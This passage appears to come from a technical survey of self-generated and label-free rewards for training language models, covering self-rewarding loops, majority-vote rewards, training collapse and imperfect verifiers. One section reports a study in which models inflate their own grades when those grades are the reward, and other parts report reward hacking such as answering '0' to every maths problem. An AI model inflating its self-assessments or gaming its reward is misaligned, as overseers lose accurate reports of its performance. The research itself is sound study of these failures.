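The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should include than every way an answer could mislead or bore its reader. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. The answers almost tripled in length and made more false claims.

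The team acknowledges that these are correlations and that nobody has yet retrained the policy on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. The instructions for the ratings without rubrics may also have widened the gap, because they told the judges to count false claims and to put a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they are close to a rubric of their own, with different priorities.

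Better judging reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.3 points under the weak judge and by about one point under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points respectively. The remaining loss may still matter despite the strong judge's good result on HealthBench, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and three-quarters of their weight rewards an answer for containing something. When the panel rated the HealthBench answers without rubrics, it gave the trained model a slightly lower overall rating than the original, 4.4 against 4.6.

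### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method uses the model being trained as the judge of its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written data, which included examples of how to grade answers. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then wrote new prompts. The model being trained answered these prompts and graded its answers, and the researchers trained it with DPO on the highest-graded and lowest-graded answers to produce the next model. The first of the three reported iterations was the fine-tuning on human data, and the other two used the model's own grades.

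On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the first iteration to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third, while the average length of its answers more than doubled. The language model that judges this benchmark tends to favour longer answers, and these win rates were not corrected for length, so part of the gain may come from length. Two rounds of self-grading are also too few to show whether the gains would have continued.

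Meta-Rewarding, the 2024 successor that also trains the grading, has the model grade the same answer several times, then compare those gradings in pairs and pick the better one in each. DPO then trains the model on the preferred and rejected gradings, as well as on pairs of answers. To limit growth in length, the method also chooses shorter answers from among those with nearly the highest grade. Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the same model writes the answers, grades them and grades the gradings. If it gives higher grades to answers with a confident tone, it is likely to prefer gradings that do the same.

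### Checking a model's grades against each other

A model trained by DPO can rank answers in two ways: by the grades it gives when prompted to act as a judge, and by DPO's implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable an answer is under the trained policy than under the reference. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop on Mistral 7B for three rounds and found that the two methods disagreed about which answer was better on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Only one method could be right when they disagreed, so their average accuracy was at most about 75%, and probably well below that.

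Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), adds a penalty during training when the two preferences differ, and applies DPO only to pairs on which they agree. It averages the prompted judge's preference over four prompts, with the answers in both orders, and applies a correction to reduce the advantage of longer answers. They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. However, penalising disagreement makes agreement weaker evidence that either preference is right, because agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed.

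Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the current model's preferences with those of the model from the round before. They use the implicit reward throughout, because they found that models of around 7 billion parameters grade poorly when prompted. Each model ranks the same five answers to a prompt. Five answers form ten pairs, and if the two rankings agree on eight of them, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. The average over all prompts, C, then softens the DPO loss:

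L = C · L(chosen over rejected) + (1 − C) · L(rejected over chosen).

This loss reaches its minimum when the policy's implied preference for the chosen answer equals C, whereas the ordinary DPO loss has no minimum. At C = 0.8, the minimum is at a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and at C = 0.5 the policy learns no preference. Because C is averaged over the whole round, it softens clear-cut and doubtful pairs by the same amount.

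The team tested this on five sets of questions with known answers, covering science, everyday social situations and school mathematics. This table gives the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Rounds of self-training | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

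The plain method's gain lasted one round, and by the fifth the model was far worse than at the start. CREAM peaked at the third round and then declined slowly. Because the questions have right answers, these figures don't depend on a judge's preferences. They are the clearest evidence here that a self-rewarding loop can damage a model if it runs long enough. However, the plain method in this test used the implicit reward, whereas Yuan and colleagues' much larger model was prompted to grade its own answers.

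The weaker Llama 2 model gained little even with CREAM, going from 49.4% to 50.5% accuracy in two rounds, while plain self-rewarding reduced its accuracy to 40.1%. Replacing the model's own rewards with those of an external reward model, helped by the known answers, raised accuracy to 59.4%. CREAM prevented most of the harm from self-rewarding but could not give the model knowledge it lacked. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that makes the same mistake in every round would count as perfectly consistent. After CREAM training, successive Llama 3 models ranked answers with a consistency of 0.92 but still chose the better of two answers at most about 70% of the time.

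### What the theoretical guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a proof that self-rewarding, with an answer's log-probability as the reward, overcomes a poor start. Let y* be the final model's most probable answer to a prompt. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of prompts on which the final model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ],

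leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The number κ₀ measures how unsure the initial model was. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the effect of a hesitant start soon disappears. The paper also proves that a single round can't reliably achieve this if κ₀ is about as large as n.

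The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The model must be able to represent the ideal result of each update. Its most probable answer must have a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round, and that answer's log-probability must always exceed the runner-up's by at least γ. The condition on c is demanding for long answers. If the most probable answer has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The term 1/√c is then nearly 40,000, and a useful bound would require something like a billion examples per round.

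The larger limitation is that the theorem is about confidence, not correctness. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With this reward and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1, each ideal update squares the odds, so the wrong answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% in three rounds. This satisfies the guarantee just as well as if the 60% answer had been right. This kind of training can help where the model is usually right, as rewarding the majority answer can, but it entrenches the error where the model is usually wrong.

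The paper describes the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That is true only if a bias shows up as uncertainty. The decline in the CREAM experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reward there was a ratio of probabilities and the theorem's assumptions may not have held. But it does show that real training loops don't always stabilise. Under plain self-rewarding, successive Llama 3 models ranked two answers in the same order less than half the time.

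### Models that control their own grade

In the loops described so far, a model's grades decide which of its answers it learns from, but the model is not directly rewarded for giving high grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) studied what happens when the grade is itself the reward. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

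In the theoretical argument, rewards lie between 0 and 1. A model that grades itself honestly earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1 because its work is imperfect, while a model that always gives itself the top grade earns 1 every time. Because honest grading brings no extra reward later, it lowers the average reward by at least 1 − r each time the model does it. The policy with the highest reward therefore always awards itself full marks, whatever it writes.

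Training may never find an optimal policy, so Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for 500 steps on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, an external score supplied the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The two conditions with self-grading used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward.

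The effect was clearest in summarisation. When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the external score was about 0.20, so the self-graded model was largely failing at the task as well as overrating its summaries. Averaged over the runs, the self-grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when it was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not.

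Part of that 0.55 may be an artefact of ROUGE, the external score used for summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so even a good summary can score low. The 0.37 difference between the two conditions is a better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral kept 75% accuracy while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task.

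These were small models on simple tasks, and exaggerating a number is about the easiest form of manipulation. Africa and Ting suggest, but did not test, that more capable models might inflate their grades even without a direct reward, for instance to influence whether a developer deploys them.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to Yuan and colleagues' method. In that method, a model that gave every answer full marks would produce no preference pairs, because no answer would score higher than another. DPO also trains the model on its answers, not on the grades it gave them. A self-rewarding model can still drift towards answers that it overrates, but training doesn't directly reward it for overrating them. It would if a developer trained the answer and the grade together, with the grade as the reward.

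## Agreement and confidence as rewards

Self-grading uses the verdicts a model gives when prompted to judge. A developer can instead calculate a reward directly from the samples, by counting how many agree or by measuring the policy's confidence in each word. These rewards need no judge, reward model or answer key, so they add little computation to the sampling that training already requires.

### Majority votes and confidence scores

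For a majority-vote reward, the policy writes N solutions to one question and a program extracts the final answer a(y) from each solution y. The reward is

r(y) = 1 if a(y) is the most common final answer among the N solutions, and 0 otherwise.

Majority voting rewards the solutions that reach the most common final answer. If 7 of 16 solutions to a maths problem end in 12 and no other answer is as common, those seven get a reward of 1 and the other nine get 0, whether or not 12 is right. The method only works where a program can extract and compare final answers, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

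Confidence rewards use the probabilities from which the policy drew each token. For a solution of T tokens, let πₜ be the policy's distribution over the next token at position t, and let U be the distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Two common rewards are

self-certainty = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

negative entropy = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) · ln πₜ(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Both rise as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. If the policy's confidence in one of them rose from 90% to 99%, negative entropy would rise from −0.33 to −0.06 and self-certainty from 0.51 to 1.61. Negative entropy can never exceed zero, whereas self-certainty has no upper limit.

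He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call rewards based on agreement or confidence *intrinsic*, because they come entirely from the policy's own outputs. They divide these rewards into certainty-based rewards, which use token probabilities, and ensemble-based rewards, which use agreement among samples. Their other main category is *external* rewards, which also need no human labels but use information from outside the policy. Some external rewards are given for predicting unlabelled text. Others use the generation–verification gap in tasks such as programming, where checking code by running it is easier than writing it. Intrinsic rewards rely on the policy being right more often when it is consistent or confident.

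### Sharpening

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy for any reward r weights each answer by e^(r/β). The majority-vote reward therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and reduces the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. He et al. call this effect *sharpening*. The table tracks a question on which a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, assuming that β = 1 and the wrong answer wins every vote.

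| | Wrong answer | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| After one round | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| After two rounds | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| After three rounds | 93% | 4% | 3% |

Each round in the table trains the policy to the optimum, while a single gradient update moves it only part of the way. The penalty is also measured from the policy at the start of each round. If it were always measured from the original policy, the wrong answer would stop at 64%.

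He et al. prove that the policy eventually gives the initial majority answer every time if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards, which also make the policy's most probable outputs more probable.

The assumption that the same answer keeps winning holds only if the sample is large or one answer has a clear lead. In the example, if the remaining 25% were scattered over many answers, the right answer would win the first vote about a third of the time, even with 64 solutions per vote.

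### Early gains and later collapse

In 2025 Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which applies the majority-vote reward to the same questions the model has to answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The majority answer among 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. A single answer from the trained model was also right more often than the original model's 64-sample vote. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately couldn't achieve this, because at best the model would give its original majority answer every time.

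Shafayat and colleagues reported in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that prolonged training on majority votes can end in reward hacking and a collapse in performance. The simplest hack is to answer "0" to every maths problem. Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a model that does this always agrees with itself and so earns the full reward.

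He and colleagues tested how general the collapse is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems and evaluated it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or slightly beat training with an answer key. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while both accuracy and the share of rewards that were correct fell.

They then tried five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Training eventually degraded in nearly every setting. When they combined all the choices that had made training more stable, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning can delay the collapse but not prevent it. However, they ran the full comparison of rewards and settings on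 only one small model.

The rewards failed in different ways, with majority voting and self-certainty degrading most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution made solutions very short, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so they do not penalise length in this way. Under these rewards, the policy padded its solutions with repeated text, which is easy to predict and so raises average confidence.

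To see sharpening on individual questions, the team also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Training on one problem also affected the model's answers to other problems. The team chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. They then tested it on two other problems it had been getting wrong, and it got both right.

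### Small datasets and a test of trainability

He et al. tested the effect of dataset size by training on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Test-time training on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition was also stable, and it raised accuracy on a different competition.

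Rewarding agreement did little harm at this scale, even when the majority answer was wrong. The team selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. Training on them reinforced those wrong answers, but accuracy on two separate competition sets still improved.

They suggest that a small dataset leads the model to memorise isolated answers without changing its general behaviour. In support of this, the 512-problem run moved about twice as far from the starting policy, in KL divergence, as the 32-problem run. GRPO may also contribute, because it provides no training signal when all the samples for a question get the same reward. On 32 problems the votes soon became almost unanimous, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree.

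He and colleagues also used the collapse as a diagnostic. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the correct ones. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, it ranged from step 14 to step 195 under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The measure predicted those gains better than the usual alternative, which compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and in 256. Measuring it for all seven models also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with the answer key.

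Seven models are a small sample for a correlation. The measure's definition compares the vote's rewards with correct ones, so calculating it that way requires an answer key, although He and colleagues also list not needing one as an advantage.

### Which models gain from their own votes

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, with 1,024 training problems in the intrinsic-reward runs. Only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining gained from majority voting, and it did so in both maths and science. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved in science but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

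In a separate test, the team kept the answer key but replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which imitates a wrong vote. Having up to 30% of the labels wrong did little harm in most settings. In maths and science, the Qwen models kept improving even when 70% of the labels were wrong, but the Llama models did worse once half were wrong. Qwen also did worse on graph puzzles once half the labels were wrong.

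Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. In maths, the Llama model reached near-perfect training rewards sooner than Qwen, but its written reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, which suggests memorisation. A language model judged the reasoning, so some of these judgements may be wrong.

The team then tried to get a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to improve with majority-vote training. They continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems. Majority-vote training then produced clear gains. There were no clear gains when they fine-tuned on only the final solutions to the same problems, and the standard instruction-tuned version of the model also failed to improve.

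### Why wrong votes can still point the right way

Wilson and colleagues argue that studying questions one at a time misses most of what happens in training. Each update adds up the contributions of hundreds of questions and applies the total to weights that all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution. A wrong vote therefore has little effect, even on its own question, unless many wrong votes push the weights in the same direction.

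They write the update from majority votes as

vote update = (1 − s) · answer-key update + m,

where m is at right angles to the answer-key update. The number s measures *shrinkage*, the part of the correct update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts roughly like a lower learning rate. The vector m is the *misdirection*, and only this part turns the update away from the correct one.

Let R be the length of m divided by the length of the answer-key update. If a share ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong majorities, then

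R² = ε · k² · [ 1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ ] / [ 1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g ].

Here k is the typical size of a wrong vote's sideways error relative to a question's correct contribution. ρₑ is the average cosine between the errors of two questions, and ρ_g is the same average for their correct contributions. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. This table shows R for invented values in which 30% of the votes are wrong, k is 1 and ρ_g is 0.02.

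| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Shared errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the correct contributions share a direction and their sum grows in proportion to the batch size. Larger batches therefore remove the misdirection from unrelated errors, no matter how many votes are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, R never falls below ε · k · √(ρₑ/ρ_g), which is 0.30 here.

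In Qwen3-4B-Base, the team measured an average cosine of 0.022 between two answer-key contributions on questions with a correct majority. On questions with a wrong majority, that average was 0.0066, while the errors introduced by the votes had an average cosine of about 0.0002, no higher than for a random reward. The first training batch had 76 questions with wrong majorities, and the team estimated that the update from the whole batch would still raise the probability of the right answer on 82% of them.

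### Error rates and shared errors

To separate how often a reward is wrong from what its errors have in common, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of an answer key's rewards for one set of solutions. They chose which rewards to reverse at random in one version, and in the other chose those of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the answer-key update, corrected for noise from sampling a limited number of questions.

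| Approximate share reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the slightly higher values reflect estimation error. The estimate for 30% random reversals was too noisy for the team to give a margin of error, but their theory predicts the same result. If each reward is independently reversed with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the answer-key update. At 30%, the expected update is 60% smaller but has the same direction. When the length rule chose which 30% of rewards to reverse, the update pointed slightly away from the answer-key update.

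On these solutions, majority voting differed from the answer key 7.5% of the time and scored 0.997. The self-certainty reward scored 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length, and an off-the-shelf reward model scored 0.98. Self-certainty and the reward model both give higher scores to the same kinds of solution, such as confident ones, on every question, so their errors don't cancel. Whether errors are independent or shared also determines what a policy can learn from a set of selected answers.

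Majority votes came equally close to the answer key on all five Qwen and Llama models that the team tested. These measurements leave out questions whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because rewards from an answer key produce no update on them. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer when all the solutions are wrong, so the comparison omits some of the worst cases for majority voting.

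### Why the runs still end differently

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, the average accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with the majority-vote reward and by 26.2 points with the answer-key reward. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority-vote reward, but to 84.5% with the answer-key reward. Majority-vote training mainly taught the model to give the answer it already gave most often more consistently.

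Training also corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. By step 20, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation in the samples would explain. The model hadn't trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on wrongly answered problems can help with different ones.

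Doubling the batch size did not close the gap between the two runs, so misdirection within single updates doesn't explain it. Wilson and colleagues did find that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, and accumulated a little faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. They did not determine how the errors build up over a longer run.

This account can be compatible with collapse, because the runs lasted only 20 steps and collapse comes later. In Yu, Su and colleagues' *RESTRAIN* (2025), majority-vote training (TTRL) improved the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, at first but collapsed after about 50 steps, on a different set of maths problems. Errors in the votes can be unrelated at first and become shared as training changes the policy. A habit of answering "0", for example, makes the same mistake on every question, and larger batches would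 only reinforce it. Wilson and colleagues didn't follow the errors through a collapse, so this explanation remains untested.

Updates that start in the right direction don't guarantee progress either. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was one of the five models for which the majority votes and the answer key agreed, but it was also the instruction-tuned model that failed to improve when trained on majority votes in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Although the two teams used different problems, the contrast suggests a model can receive nearly the right updates and still learn little that carries over to new questions.

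The two accounts also differ in their advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors may accumulate when the same questions are reused. He and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a few dozen questions was safe but training on thousands was not. Small datasets may be safe because they change the policy little, which would also limit what the policy can gain from them.

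### How a question settles on one answer

When two answers start close together, chance decides which one the first few votes favour, and later votes amplify that lead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability of each outcome. In the simplest version, where training adjusts each answer's score separately, the second-placed answer wins with probability of about

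1 − Φ( g / (σ · √η) ).

Here g is the initial difference in log-probability between the two leading answers, σ measures the noise in the votes, η is the effective step size and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. In a simulated question with ten options, eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. According to the formula, cutting the step size to a quarter would reduce this to about 15%. With smaller steps, training averages over more votes before either answer gets far ahead, so the initial leader is more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

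In a real network, the probabilities of different answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes a third answer less likely can also widen the gap between the two leading answers. A formula that ignored this effect matched real training only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the step size by 12 to 40. They therefore measured, before training, how strongly an update to each answer would change the probabilities of the others, and used these measurements to simulate the competition between answers.

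The tests of the forecasts used multiple-choice questions with ten options, two Qwen models and a Llama model. A question counted as settled once one option reached a probability of 95%. Training continued for up to 300 more steps on 1,792 settled questions, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them. The forecasts had a mean squared error 0.057 to 0.084 lower than that of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, which the forecasts did not use. The forecast probabilities were too extreme in some settings and too cautious in others, so they are more reliable for ranking questions than as exact odds.

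In sets of 64 questions trained together with shared weights, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the simulation's prediction of 67%. It won 83% of the time when the questions didn't influence one another. This confirms that questions affect each other's outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues argue, but the influence need not favour the right answer.

The law predicts which answer the model will settle on for a question, but not whether that answer is right. A developer could use it to find questions where the final answer is still undecided and collect human labels for those. Hwang and colleagues tested only one-token answers, and competition between long written solutions may work differently.

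### Checking the votes with a tool

A developer can give more weight to solutions that pass an outside check. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a small coding model translate each solution into a Python program and run it. If the program's result matched the solution's answer, the solution counted as more than one vote, usually five. Suppose eight of 13 solutions give the same wrong answer and five give the right one. If one of the wrong solutions and three of the right ones pass the check, the right answer wins by 17 votes to 12.

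Test-time training with ordinary votes raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 7.7% to 15.8%, and training with checked votes raised it to 20.8%. Checking helped less on the easier problems in MATH-500, where accuracy was 73.0% with ordinary votes and 74.6% with checked votes. Checked votes did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. When the policy wrote the checking programs, its AIME accuracy was 16.7%, so most of the improvement from checking for this model depended on a separate checker.

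The method doesn't require a very accurate checker. The coding model checked this policy's solutions with only 73% accuracy, which is why a moderate bonus worked better than discarding every solution that failed. But with a checker of only half a billion parameters, the votes became less stable than ordinary votes.

Liao and colleagues also tried logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The starting model solved 52.1% of them. Training on ordinary votes reduced this to 48.6%, and training on votes checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. An outside check seems most useful when the model's common answers are often wrong but a program can test them exactly.

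In a related experiment, He and colleagues rewarded models for arithmetic puzzle solutions that passed the models' own checks. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checks, but then recovered while the true reward kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

### Giving weak majorities less influence

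Yu and colleagues' method, RESTRAIN, reduces the influence of doubtful votes without an outside check. It treats every answer in the sample as possibly correct and weights each by how often it appears, so minority answers keep some influence. If no answer appears at least three times among 16 solutions, it penalises all 16. It also gives less weight to questions that the original model answered inconsistently.

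Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 maths problems. They compared RESTRAIN with TTRL and with two remedies from Shafayat and colleagues. One remedy takes all the votes before training starts, and the other trains only on questions with strong majorities. This table gives average accuracy on six maths and science benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
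| TTRL | 42.2% |
| Strong majorities only | 42.8% |
| Votes taken before training | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| Answer key | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN almost matched training with the answer key overall, but only because it did better on the two science benchmarks. On the four maths benchmarks, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training with the answer key. With an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, RESTRAIN averaged 35.8% across all six benchmarks, ahead of TTRL at 30.6% but behind training with the answer key at 39.6%.

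Weighting minority answers was the most important component. Without it, training collapsed and average accuracy fell to 37.5%, slightly below that of the untrained model. Doubling the penalty from its best value also sharply reduced accuracy. A developer without labelled questions would find it hard to choose these settings.

### Separating the reward from the policy

When one policy supplies both the solutions and the votes, a mistake it makes confidently also earns a high reward. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure this dependence as

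coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|,

where r is the reward used in training and r̃ is the reward that the policy's own samples would have given. With ordinary majority voting the two are identical, so the coupling is 1. High coupling does no harm when the majority is right, but it strengthens the error when the majority is wrong.

In controlled experiments on arithmetic problems, Tan and colleagues also varied the direction of the reward's errors while holding their total size fixed. Rewarding wrong solutions did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Majority voting is prone to rewarding wrong solutions, and its errors shifted further in that direction as training went on.

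Their remedy trains two policies on different questions and pools their votes. Suppose one policy gives a wrong answer five times in eight and the right one three times, while the other gives the right answer six times and the same wrong one once. The right answer wins by nine votes to six. The method also gives partial credit to minority answers when the pooled vote is uncertain, and merges the two policies into one model after training. But two policies that start from the same model are likely to share many mistakes, which pooling can't correct.

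With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 25.7% to 37.5%. Ordinary majority voting raised it to 33.0%, the best competing method without labels to 35.3%, and training with an answer key to 38.9%. The method also lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, from 54.8% to 52.8%. Ordinary majority voting lowered that share more, to 47.1%, while training with an answer key raised it slightly, to 55.5%.

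## Tests, checkers and benchmark scores as rewards

Researchers usually judge label-free training by how close it comes to training with an answer key. But the programs that compare answers with the key make mistakes, as do the test suites that check code. Training on their results, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), therefore still relies on a proxy.

### What a test suite leaves open

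Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the test suite runs it on [1, 2, 3], [5, 9] and [2, 7]. A function that returns the last number in the list passes all three tests. It would fail if the suite also included [4, 1], but other wrong functions would still pass, because a finite suite covers only a few of the possible inputs.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects measurements of such errors. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. Better tests are hard to write. When language models wrote repaired tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct patch.

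Mathematics checkers tend to fail in the opposite direction, rarely accepting a wrong answer but often rejecting a right one in an unexpected format. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Even the formal proof checker Lean can certify only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

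### False positives and false negatives

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Let a be the share of wrong answers it accepts and b the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Because of the subtraction, how strongly training favours right answers depends on J, the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The division adds a further scaling factor. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

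This formula treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable, but they affect a group of answers differently. If all eight answers are right and the verifier rejects one, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, which moves probability from one right answer to the others. If all eight are wrong and the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer gets +2.65, so training reinforces a wrong answer on a question where a correct verifier would have had no effect.

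A policy can learn to avoid false rejections that follow a pattern. For example, if a checker rejects "1/2" because the key says "0.5", the policy can learn to write decimals, and the error no longer matters. But if a test suite consistently accepts an incorrect function that returns the last number, the reward does not push the policy to stop writing it.

When errors are random, the measured difference in harm between false positives and false negatives is modest. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Rad and colleagues in which code training reached a score of 20.8 without errors. With J held at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False negatives still hurt training, and Xu and colleagues raised a model's mathematics score from 51.8 to 54.5 by correcting the ones their checker made.

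### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 exercises from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each time an exercise came up, they randomly decided whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of answers. They then scored the models on 90 other exercises with correct tests.

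Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. Noise rates from 5% to 20% lowered it by less than one percentage point, 25% by 1.4 points and 30% by 2.0 points. At 40%, the drop was substantial. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points.

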